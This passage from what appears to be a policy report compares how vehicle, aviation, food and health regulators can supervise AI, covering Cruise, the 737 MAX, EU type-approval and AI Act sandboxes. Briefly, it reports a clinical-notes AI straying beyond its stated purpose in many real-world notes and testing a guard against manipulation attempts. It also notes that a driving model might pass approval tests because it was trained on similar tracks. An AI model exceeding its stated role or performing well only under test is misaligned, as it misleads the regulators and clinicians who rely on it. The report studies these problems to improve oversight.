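(1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000.

The agency could answer the question sooner with Waymo's driving logs, if it gets them and has someone who can search them for every encounter with a bus. The crash-reporting order doesn't help, because it doesn't cover cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone.

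NHTSA aims to finish a review of this kind within 120 days, which would be by 9 March 2027. The reviews in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample had been open for 488 days on average. At that pace, this review would end in March 2028, and Waymo will probably have changed its software many times by then.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

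Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department's suspension order, they showed officials video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The department learned of it from another government agency, which the order does not name. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

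Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. A law firm the company hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging.

The crash reports that Cruise filed with NHTSA under the standing order also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

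California's Department of Motor Vehicles compared notes with another authority and then watched a video to the end. Neither step required any knowledge of machine learning. The case supports joint supervision in its simplest form, since the department might have learned of the dragging much later on its own. Because Cruise needed a state permit, California could take its cars off the road eleven days after receiving the video. NHTSA issues no such permits and would have had to build a defect case. Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its cars that November.

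### The 737 MAX and who checked its software

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off the program repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft before airlines can use it, so its formal powers far exceed NHTSA's. But the law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to do the checks on its behalf. The transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Around 1,500 Boeing employees did these checks on the company's aircraft, supervised by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

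Boeing's original version of MCAS acted only at high speed and needed a second signal besides the angle sensor. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, dropped the second signal there and let it move the tail much further. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel recommended that the agency keep enough specialists of its own, including experts on how pilots interact with automated systems.

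The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives was more critical in September 2020. It found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to an MCAS fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, a result classed as catastrophic, and Boeing had not told the FAA about it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

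A committee appointed by the transport secretary disagreed in part. In January 2020 it judged the delegation system effective and advised the FAA to keep and improve it. Accident rates had fallen for decades under that system, which is a good argument against abolishing it but doesn't show that the FAA understood the software whose review it had delegated.

Missing information doesn't explain why the FAA didn't ground the Boeing 737 MAX between the two crashes. In December 2018, after the first crash, in Indonesia, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told airlines how pilots should respond to a malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, after China, the EU and many others had already done so.

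A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The FAA kept most of its staff in 2025, with a net loss of 2.6 per cent between January and late October, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Staffing, Outside FAA, Down 21 Percent Since Inauguration*. But Behm testified that a third of inspector posts were vacant at the office that oversees United Airlines. That office checks maintenance, not new designs, so its vacancies are weak evidence of how well the FAA can supervise software.

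MCAS was software with fixed rules, not machine learning, and a competent engineer could have read those rules in full and worked out their consequences. Nobody can do that with a neural network, so the case isn't evidence of whether the FAA could judge one. But it does show that a regulator with engineers, money and the power to refuse approval can still miss a dangerous change when the maker does most of the checking. The maker would have an even larger advantage with a learned system, since only the maker has the training data.

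### Approval before sale in Europe

The EU leaves AI in vehicles and aircraft to sector law. A national type-approval authority, such as Germany's KBA or the Dutch RDW, must approve a car model before its maker can sell it, and the approval is then valid across the EU. Organisations called technical services do much of the laboratory and track testing.

In 2022 the EU adopted detailed rules for approving fully automated vehicles, with a limit of 1,500 vehicles per type each year. The maker must show how it manages safety from design to daily operation and describe the roads and conditions the system is built for. The approval authority reviews this evidence, has the vehicle tested on a track and in traffic, and judges whether the maker's simulations are realistic. After approval, the maker must report serious incidents. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance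 on interpreting the rules, which gives smaller authorities some shared expertise.

Germany had already gone further with a 2021 law that lets driverless vehicles operate in approved areas. The KBA assesses the vehicle, and an authority in the relevant state approves the area. In December 2021 the KBA approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives in motorway traffic jams and lets the driver look away from the road. This was the first such approval under the UN's international rules. The KBA therefore has several years of experience with real systems, though far fewer of them are on the road than Waymo or Tesla cars.

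European authorities approved Volkswagen's diesel cars for sale without catching that the company had programmed the engines to recognise official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads in the United States, and American regulators took up the case in 2015. The EU now requires member states to test cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations a year, and lets the Commission fine manufacturers. A driving model might also do well on an approval track because its training covered similar tracks, even if nobody intended to cheat. Testing on unannounced routes would be a sensible precaution.

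The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has prepared for AI more openly than any other regulator covered so far. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company, on how to certify a neural network that finds the runway from camera images. That work showed that the usual method doesn't carry over, because aviation engineers trace every line of code back to a written requirement, and a trained network has no lines that correspond to a requirement such as "recognise a runway in fog".

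EASA's approach to AI is called "learning assurance". An applicant defines the conditions in which the system will work, shows that the training and test data cover them, keeps the training data separate from the test data, and demonstrates that the trained model behaves the same way once installed on the aircraft's computer. For a system that recognizes runways in images, an EASA reviewer might ask how many images show wet runways at dusk, and what the system does when it sees a road that looks like a runway. In November 2025 the agency turned this approach into its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, starting with systems that assist or work alongside humans. Few airliners use such systems in safety-critical roles yet, so there is good evidence that EASA has prepared to supervise them but very little about how well its supervision works.

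### Britain's authorisation scheme

Britain chose to license the company as well as approve the vehicle. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel legally without a human monitoring it, and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company is responsible for how the car drives, rather than the person in the driver's seat, and the authorities can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

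The law also addresses what went wrong in San Francisco. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information about its vehicles or gives false information, and the senior manager responsible can also be guilty. Government inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, and ministers must monitor and report on how authorised vehicles perform.

Most of this work is still preparation. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme that also requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. Officials still have to define "careful and competent" in a way that testers can measure. They could compare crash rates, which takes many millions of miles of driving, or judge individual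 manoeuvres as a driving examiner does, which is quicker but could miss rare failures.

### Skill, data, powers or willingness

Lack of data explains the largest share of these failures. The FAA's engineers didn't know how MCAS had changed, and California's officials didn't know that the car had moved again. A central AI authority would have received the same partial video and outdated description. NHTSA's order shows that a regulator can improve its data by asking simple questions, such as whether the system was on, that any carmaker with decent records can answer.

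Once regulators know the facts, their powers matter. California stopped Cruise in days because it could withdraw a permit. NHTSA has mostly had to wait for recalls, which makers carry out by updating their own software. The FAA had the strongest powers of the three but delegated much of their use, so its powers alone did not protect passengers.

Regulators need technical expertise most when they judge repairs and approve systems before use. An inspector can see that a car ran a red light, but NHTSA needs specialists to judge whether Waymo's next update will work safely on streets where nobody has recorded a failure. Seven people could hardly do that for every company, and four cannot. EASA's experience shows that a sector regulator can build this expertise if it starts years before the products arrive and works on real examples.

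Willingness to act is the hardest to measure, because an agency that doesn't act can usually say it was still gathering evidence. The FAA's December 2018 estimate is a rare record of what the agency believed while the aircraft kept flying. An AI authority with no ties to aircraft makers might have grounded the 737 MAX sooner, but it would have been less likely to know that four seconds is too little time for a pilot to react while facing several alarms.

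## What food authorities can and cannot supervise

Vehicle and aviation authorities know that judging software is part of their job, but food authorities have very little AI to supervise under the EU AI Act, even though food companies use a lot of it. Neither of the Act's high-risk lists includes food law, so software that grades meat, predicts contamination or chooses which restaurant to inspect next is mostly outside the high-risk rules. The Dutch food authority (NVWA) will check AI in toys, gas appliances and other consumer goods, but the cabinet's plan does not assign it the AI used in slaughterhouses.

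The gap extends to the whole food supply. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses covers critical infrastructure in digital networks, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food. Other EU laws do treat large food producers and wholesalers as essential, and require many of them to manage cybersecurity risks. A big dairy must therefore protect its control software from hackers, but the AI Act sets no standard for how reliable that software must be.

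### Four AI systems in one plant

The Act still applies to some of the AI in a food factory. Under the Dutch plan and existing law, a nut-packing plant could answer to three authorities for four AI systems.

| AI system | What could go wrong | Main rules | Dutch authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor that stops a blade when a hand comes near | A worker loses a finger | Machinery law | Labour inspectorate |
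| Camera that rejects mouldy nuts | Contaminated food reaches shops | Food law | Food authority |
| Software that rates workers and assigns tasks | Unfair treatment | AI Act, high-risk rules | Data protection authority |
| Chatbot that answers customers' allergy questions | Wrong advice | Food information law, AI Act disclosure rule | Food authority, data protection authority |

The AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 will clearly matter for the blade sensor. It is doubtful whether they will cover the camera. A camera that looks for mould is meant to protect people's health, so it fits the European Union's amended definition of a safety component. But the definition excludes quality control unrelated to safety, and a seller might describe the camera as a grading tool.

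Even if the camera counts as a safety component, machinery law is mainly about injuries caused by the machine. It also requires that food machines not contaminate what they process, but that rule doesn't obviously cover a clean machine that fails to detect contamination already there. The labour inspectorate has little reason to look for mould, and the food authority has no power over the machine's design.

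### How food AI fails

Farmers use trained models to spot plant diseases, predict milk yields and spray pesticide only where a camera detects weeds. Factories use them to separate fresh fruit from rotten, and laboratories use them to identify bacteria. Other programs search delivery records for irregularities or forecast where crops are likely to become contaminated.

The simplest failure is a sorting machine that leaves rotten fruit on the belt. A forecast that wrongly shows low risk causes harm indirectly, when a manager relies on it and cancels a test. A sprayer can work as designed and still cause harm if cheaper spraying leads farmers to use more pesticide. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket chain's recipe chatbot suggested a drink whose ingredients would have produced chlorine gas. Food inspectors check what a shop sells, so their checks wouldn't cover a recipe for a drink the shop didn't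 sell.

Dependence on software is a separate danger, whether or not the software uses AI. GAO's November 2026 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes how a 2021 ransomware attack on a global meat company closed some of the world's largest slaughterhouses and caused meat shortages in several countries.

### A camera that misses mouldy nuts

Suppose a Dutch company packs pistachios and uses an AI camera to remove mouldy ones. Some moulds produce aflatoxins, poisons that can cause liver cancer after years of exposure. EU law allows at most 10 micrograms per kilogram in ready-to-eat pistachios. A food inspector samples a batch, and the laboratory finds 25 micrograms per kilogram.

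The inspector can act on that result without knowing that a camera was involved. EU food law presumes the whole batch is unsafe unless a detailed assessment shows otherwise. The packer must withdraw it, recall any bags consumers have bought and inform the authority. The packer's records show who supplied the nuts and which shops received them.

A food business is responsible for the safety of its food whatever tools it uses, so the packer is still responsible if the camera is at fault. It can try to recover its losses from the camera's supplier under their contract. A consumer could in theory also claim against the supplier, because new EU liability rules treat software as a product if it is put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it would be close to impossible to prove that a cancer came from one bag of nuts.

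The inspector then turns to the packer's hazard plan. EU hygiene law requires food businesses to identify the steps at which they can control a hazard, monitor those steps, verify that the controls work and review the plan when the product or process changes. She asks when the packer last ran nuts with known mould through the machine, and learns that it was the previous autumn, before the packer began buying a variety with darker shells. She can require the packer to have every batch tested until it shows that the camera works on the new variety. She needs to know how to check a control, which food inspectors do all the time, but not how a neural network works.

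She can't easily discover that the same camera is failing elsewhere. Suppose 40 plants use it, and food authorities test five batches a year at each. Normally 2 per cent of batches exceed the limit, but with the faulty camera 6 per cent do. The chance that a plant's five samples all pass is

0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73,

so about 29 of the 40 plants would have a clean record for the year. Most of the others would have a single failure, which looks like bad luck. Across all 40 plants, however, 12 of the 200 samples should fail instead of four. If nothing were wrong, 12 or more failures would occur less than once in a thousand years of testing.

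Someone therefore has to pool the results and know which plants use the camera. Countries already share warnings about unsafe food through the EU's rapid alert system, but an analyst who saw more warnings about pistachios would probably blame the harvest. If inspectors recorded the sorting system and its software version with each sample, the analyst could compare plants that packed the same harvest with different cameras. NHTSA did something similar for cars when it ordered companies to report whether the driving software was on in a crash.

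The camera's supplier isn't a food business, so the inspector's powers over the packer's premises, documents and computer systems don't extend to the supplier's training data. EU-funded test facilities for farm and food AI could measure the camera's accuracy, but food law doesn't oblige the supplier to use them. An authority under the AI Act can examine any AI system it has reason to think is dangerous. However, it would check the camera against the Act's requirements, few of which apply to a system outside the high-risk rules.

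### Authorities that use AI themselves

Food authorities have so far done more to use AI than to supervise it. The FDA began testing machine learning on seafood imports in 2019 and reported that it could nearly triple the chance of identifying a shipment that posed a health concern. Covington's *FDA Releases Its Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables and Guidance Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists AI among the tools the agency plans to use this year to strengthen its oversight of imported food. In IFT's *FDA Deputy Commissioner Details Food Safety Priorities*, an FDA official named Prater also describes an agreement with a growers' association to share anonymised data, which the agency hopes to use to build predictive models.

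This work could give food authorities some of the skill they need for supervision. A data scientist who checks the FDA's import model compares its predictions with laboratory results, and could test the pistachio camera in much the same way. But a model for choosing inspections can hide faults. If it learns from past violations, plants with clean records will get fewer inspections, including most of the 29 in the example. Chicago's model for scheduling restaurant inspections, introduced in 2015, used the inspector's identity as one of its predictors. Some inspectors recorded more violations than others, so the data partly reflected who did the inspection.

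The first recommendation to Britain's Food Standards Agency in its Science Council's *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* is to publish guidance for food businesses on using AI responsibly to assure safety and comply with the law. Such guidance could include retesting the pistachio packer's camera after every change of variety, and local inspectors could then ask whether the packer had done so. In February 2026 the agency also presented its work on AI to a group that discusses food and farm data, according to the Eco Working Group's *Summary of EWG meeting 23 February 2026* (2026).

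South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, like the FDA, regulates both food and medical devices. Its experience with AI comes mostly from devices. In January 2025, a separate law on digital medical products took effect, and the ministry published guidance on medical devices that use generative AI. For food, it has automated the review of some import declarations, but that system mainly applies coded rules, so it is closer to ordinary software than to a trained model.

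A Korean reviewer who has assessed diagnostic software could help a food inspector plan a test of a sorting camera. Their powers would still differ, because a medical device maker has to submit evidence before sale and a camera maker does not. Korea's AI Basic Act has a gap like the one in Europe, since its list of high-impact uses leaves out food.

None of the three authorities appears to publish how many people work on AI in food. The available American figures cover general staff cuts and don't show whether the food programme kept its data scientists. In March 2025 the US health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time posts, but said it would spare food inspectors. Inklebarger (2026), in *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’*, reported that nearly 250,000 federal jobs had been lost under President Trump, some of them at the FDA and the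 Department of Agriculture.

### Fifteen agencies and thirty laws

The United States has long divided the supervision of food safety among federal agencies. *Food Safety* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 15 agencies that administer at least 30 laws on the safety and quality of food. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers almost 80 per cent of the food supply, and the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed egg products. The FDA oversees a factory's frozen cheese pizza, but the Department of Agriculture inspects its pepperoni pizza. If both production lines used the same AI camera, a fault could appear in both agencies' records.

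GAO has criticised this arrangement for decades. It put food safety on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2007, and argues that fragmentation leads to inconsistent oversight, poor coordination and wasted resources. In 2017 it asked the president's office for a national food safety strategy, but officials said in January 2025 that they had no plans for one. Congress also passed a law to create a commission on food safety, but by December 2021 GAO could find no evidence that anyone had formed it.

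Some results have been disappointing. The Department of Agriculture aimed to cut the share of poultry samples containing the salmonella types that commonly make people ill by 4 per cent, but the share rose by 22 per cent. Divided oversight may have contributed, but GAO's figures can't show how much because the United States has no undivided system for comparison.

Some failures also lie within one agency, and a merger would not by itself fix them. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) reports that the FDA has missed its legal targets for food inspections since fiscal year 2018, has completed only 41 of the 46 requirements GAO examined in a 2011 food safety law, and has no systematic way of assessing whether its rules prevent illness. News From The States' *A summer of recalls exposes holes in the nation's food safety net* (2026) links the summer's record cyclospora outbreak to iceberg lettuce. The FDA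 is the main regulator of lettuce, so the outbreak is also weak evidence against dividing oversight among agencies.

Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI, because the FDA and the Department of Agriculture share responsibility for it across the food sector. In November GAO found that they had not fully met five of 16 requirements, all in information sharing and emergency preparedness. Both agencies blamed a lack of money and staff, which may be the reason but is also the explanation an agency would prefer.

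### Seven countries that merged

GAO's *Food Safety* (2005) examined Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which had each reorganised to put one agency in charge of managing food safety or enforcing food safety law. Denmark moved nearly all its food safety work, including inspections, into one agency. Germany created a federal coordinating body but left inspections to its 16 states.

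Officials, companies and consumer groups in these countries reported less overlap between inspections, clearer responsibilities and more consistent or timely enforcement. Dutch officials expected to need 25 per cent fewer administrative and management staff. But most countries paid for new buildings or laboratory equipment as part of their mergers, and some did less food safety work while they reorganised.

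GAO's study can't show that merging agencies made food safer. No country had compared its new system with the old one, and officials said that too many other factors affect how often people fall ill. Several of the new agencies were no more than three years old. GAO relied mostly on interviews and couldn't check most of the figures it received. The officials who ran the new agencies had an interest in calling them a success, although the industry and consumer groups had less reason to praise them. The two main American food agencies objected that the seven countries were much smaller than the United States. GAO replied that, like the United States, they were rich countries whose consumers expected safe food.

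Later events support both sides. Ireland's food safety authority discovered horsemeat in beef burgers in January 2013 by testing them, although nobody had fallen ill. Britain's National Audit Office found after the scandal that splitting some of the Food Standards Agency's work between ministries in 2010 had caused confusion. But the merged Dutch authority received a tip in November 2016 that someone was using the insecticide fipronil in chicken sheds, and the contaminated eggs became a public scandal only the following summer.

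Germany's coordinating model faced a severe test in 2011, when a dangerous strain of E. coli killed more than 50 people. Hamburg officials at first wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers. A task force of federal and state experts, based at the federal food safety office, then traced the outbreak to sprouts from a single farm in Lower Saxony by comparing delivery records from dozens of places where people had fallen ill. The experts could do this because food law requires every business to record its suppliers. It doesn't require packers to record which version of a sorting program checked each batch, so a task force looking for a common software fault would first have to ask every plant what software it had used.

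## What regulatory sandboxes teach regulators

Most food inspectors have never had to examine a trained model. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's guidance, are one way to give regulators that experience before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Governments mainly promote sandboxes as help for firms, and few schemes have tried to measure whether regulators gain new skills.

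### How an AI Act sandbox works

Suppose a start-up is developing software that predicts which hospital patients are likely to fall. Under Articles 57 and 58 of the Act, the start-up applies to the authority that runs the sandbox and should get an answer within three months. Small companies normally take part free of charge. The start-up and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the goals, conditions, tests and time limit. While the firm trains and tests its software, the authority explains which legal requirements apply and what it expects. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority must be involved.

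The tests can include real patients. Article 59 also lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, provided the project serves an important public interest such as health and the data stay in a closed environment. Article 60 lets firms test many high-risk systems on real users outside a sandbox for six months, extendable once by another six.

The authority can stop a test that reveals a serious risk the firm can't reduce. At the end, it writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and the lessons. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must count the report in the firm's favour when they later assess the product, though it is not a certificate. The firm is also safe from fines under the Act if it kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith, but it still has to pay compensation if it harms someone.

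Each member state must have at least one sandbox. The July amendments delayed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027 (Council of the EU). The AI Office may also set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found that only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

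Germany's cost estimate for its sandbox covers only guidance, not computing facilities or data for firms to use. Its network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, piloted the procedure in 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse. According to the agency's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), two medical device companies took part for about five months. Both products were at an early stage and neither firm had test data that met the legal requirements, so there was no technical testing. The main issue was how the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law overlap.

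A device inspector needs to understand that overlap, but this is legal knowledge rather than technical AI expertise. The report also calls technical AI expertise essential for the staff who run a sandbox, so an authority needs some expertise before it can use a sandbox to gain more. The report recommends admitting only firms that have software and data ready to test.

### Four schemes

The table shows what changed at the regulator in four schemes. Only Spain's follows the AI Act.

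| Scheme | Products | Guidance | Staffing | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox | 12 admitted, 11 finished | 16 non-binding guides | No public figures | None yet, as the high-risk rules have not started |
| UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock | 11 in two phases | Recommendations for future guidance | No public figures | None documented |
| EU aviation agency's work with Daedalean | Neural networks for aircraft | Part of its first machine-learning guidance | No public figures | None documented |
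| Utah's prescription pilot | 1 | New review steps for later pilots | Outside clinical reviewers | Stricter test for the software, two drugs removed |

### Spain

Spain admitted twelve high-risk systems to its AI sandbox in April 2025 and closed it in June 2026. It had received 44 applications. The participating firms received training and advice, then adapted their systems, and finally had them checked against the EU AI Act's requirements (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox*, 2026).

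Officials would have learned most about judging an AI system from the final check. The ministry does not seem to have published how the systems performed, how often officials disagreed with a company's own assessment, or whether officials ran any tests themselves. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes the help the firms received as training and consulting.

The clearest result is a set of 16 guides on the Act, which AESIA published in December 2025 while the sandbox was still running. They include technical guides to particular requirements and a manual with self-assessment checklists. According to the OECD, participants, technical contractors, the authorities and a group of expert advisers worked on them. The guides can help inspectors who never took part in the sandbox, but some of the knowledge behind them may have left with the contractors.

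The sandbox did little to train sector regulators directly, because the ministry ran it with AESIA's support. A government bill from May 2026 could change that. It would let market surveillance authorities open their own sandboxes in the sectors they supervise, and would require the authorities that make policy for those sectors to take part. A medical device authority could then learn by working on devices itself instead of relying on another body's guide.

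### The AI Airlock

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses its sandbox to explore weaknesses in its own rules, not to certify products. The pilot, which ended in spring 2025, covered four products. The MHRA accepted seven of 51 applicants for the next phase, and its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the findings.

One of the seven, TORTUS, listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. Its maker tested two safeguards in a controlled setting and then in real use that was kept separate from treatment decisions. A filter that removes invented content worked in both settings. A guard against attempts to manipulate the software worked in the controlled test but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. A regulator that had seen only the controlled test would have overestimated the guard's effect in real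 use.

TORTUS also strayed beyond its stated purpose, for example by moving from recording towards influencing a diagnosis, in about 39 per cent of real-world notes without safeguards and 20 per cent with them. An inspector who relied on the manufacturer's statement of purpose would miss that. The product's precision was high, at 98.9 per cent, but workshop participants expected doctors to check such software less carefully as they came to trust it. The MHRA concluded that human oversight can weaken over a product's lifetime. It discussed measuring how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit it, and any inspector could request those measurements.

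The workshops are weak evidence that working on real products changes how people judge them. Participants gave weight to wording and disclaimers when they discussed in the abstract whether software counts as a medical device, but they judged by what the product did once they saw concrete examples, such as a weight-loss assistant that combined several harmless features. The participants included firms, doctors and officials, so this doesn't show how much the MHRA's own staff learned.

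Those staff got little practice in testing. Four of the seven products went only through workshops. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the firms did all the testing and analysis for the other three themselves, while the regulator helped frame the questions and advised on methods. An outside evaluator, Woodnewton, found clear evidence that the MHRA had learned and built its capability. But Woodnewton relied on interviews, observation and questionnaires, which are better at showing whether people felt they had learned than whether they could now find a fault.

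Participants told the evaluator that the programme needed more technical AI experts, and the experts wanted testing to last six to twelve months instead of about five. The most consistent complaint was that the findings had not yet become clear guidance. The report makes 31 recommendations, including legal provisions for approving planned software updates in advance, and its findings went to a national commission on AI in healthcare. Bodies that certify devices for the British market sat on the programme's expert committee, so some of the lessons may already have reached the people who assess manufacturers' files.

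A third phase opened in October 2026 with three years of funding. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, it will focus on monitoring devices after sale and allow longer tests. Health regulators' biggest data gaps are in post-sale monitoring, so they could learn more from this phase than from another round of workshops.

### Aviation

The EU aviation agency (EASA) worked with Daedalean on neural networks, which led to its "learning assurance" approach. This is the best-documented case of a regulator turning joint work with a firm into guidance, although it was done under a research contract without the AI Act's protection from fines. The first report came out in March 2020, and a second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, produced another 136 pages. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) says that the agency used findings from both projects when it drafted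 its first usable machine-learning guidance, which it released for consultation in April 2021.

EASA went from a report to draft guidance in about a year, while the MHRA was still planning most of its guidance two years after its pilot began. EASA's task was easier in one respect, because it studied a narrow question with one company. EASA's engineers also worked on the method with the company and co-wrote the reports, which probably taught them more than reading a firm's results would have.

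Even so, Daedalean's need for secrecy limited who could learn from the project. An appendix on whether the graphics chips used for AI could meet aviation hardware rules stayed confidential until Daedalean released it and EASA added it to the public report in January 2024. Other manufacturers and national authorities went without it for more than two years.

### Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend or relax a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The software does not handle controlled substances or change doses. In the first phase, a doctor had to approve every renewal.

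The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after the software was in use. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that each refill requires clinical judgment and asked the office to suspend the programme. The office continued it, but the board set up a working group that now reviews new proposals. The office had AI expertise but needed doctors to help with the medical questions it had taken on. It had about 40 proposals by then and asked the board for help judging them, according to the State of Utah's slide presentation *Healthcare AI*.

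The pilot has at least produced data on the software's decisions, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results after five months. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. If the software had acted alone, it would have granted six or seven of the 100 requests before a doctor was ready to approve them. Doctors thought about nine of the 28 referrals were unnecessary.

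The office also changed the agreement. According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately. By the same calculation as for Waymo and the school buses, 250 prescriptions without a harmful error would rule out an error rate above about 1.2 per cent. Under the old rule, a group of rarely used medicines with only 20 of the 250 prescriptions could have moved to lighter supervision even though its error rate might have been as high as 14 per cent. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. It isn't clear whether the data or the board's criticism prompted these changes, but they are the only ones in the four cases that a regulator demonstrably made for a product in use.

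New health pilots in Utah, which cover acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, October 2026). The evaluators bring expertise to the programme, but the office will learn less if it only receives their conclusions.

### What financial sandboxes have measured

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first financial regulatory sandbox in 2016. The best quantitative evidence on it comes from a 2020 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and were about 50 per cent more likely to raise any. Comparing early participants with firms that entered later, and with similar firms that never took part, gave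 similar results.

This is good evidence that the sandbox helped firms, perhaps partly because investors took admission as a sign of quality. But the researchers didn't measure what the regulator learned. The result could have been the same even if officials learned nothing, provided investors trusted the regulator's choice of firms.

### Few firms, small teams and close contact

Critics argue that regulators meet too few firms in sandboxes, and that those firms are unusually cooperative. Spain admitted 12 of 44 applicants and the Airlock 7 of 51. A company that volunteers to show its data to a regulator is unlikely to be hiding a fault, so a sandbox would not have prepared California's officials for Cruise's missing footage. Supporters can reply that regulators don't need a representative sample to learn a method, because an inspector who has followed one model through retraining knows what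 to ask about the next. This is a fair reply about testing methods, but inspectors can't learn from a sandbox how common violations are or where to look for them.

Lessons from a sandbox may also stay with the few people who run it. This is a particular problem in Germany, where the network agency will run the sandbox while state authorities inspect medical devices and lifts. The agency's advisory centre could pass on the lessons in the courses it may offer. Better still, state inspectors could join the projects for products they will later supervise. CIPL, a data policy think tank attached to a law firm, recommends publishing exit reports or summaries (CIPL 2025). The AI Act allows this only if both the firm and the authority agree, so the most instructive failures may stay private.

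Closeness to firms is a harder problem. If an authority has helped a company design its human oversight and later finds that oversight inadequate, it has to criticise its own advice. Protection from fines makes this worse, because the company can point to the guidance it followed. Supporters reply that the authority can still order corrections, and that relying on a manufacturer's own checks, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, is riskier than early contact. In Utah, the office's health advisory group includes a critic, Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warned that suppliers might expand such software without proper scrutiny.

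To protect its independence, an authority could bar sandbox officials only from inspecting the firms they had advised. They could still use what they had learned when inspecting competitors' products, as long as they kept the advised firms' secrets. This would be more useful than keeping sandbox staff and inspectors entirely separate, which would prevent inspectors from learning anything first-hand in the sandbox.

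### Test facilities for health and food

The EU also helps fund four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, where firms can test AI with proper equipment. The networks started in 2023 with more than 220 million euros from the EU and member states. The health network, led by the Charité hospital in Berlin, links hospitals, laboratories and research institutes where companies can try out medical AI and robots. The farming and food network, led by the Fondazione Bruno Kessler research institute in Trento, Italy, offers test fields, farms and laboratories for products such as weeding robots and sorting systems.

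These facilities could provide the testing that a guidance-only sandbox lacks. The German pilot report raises the idea of working with partners that already have test environments, though it leaves open how to organise such partnerships. But the facilities mainly serve firms, which normally receive the test results. An inspector learns from the tests only if the firm shares the results or the authority takes part.

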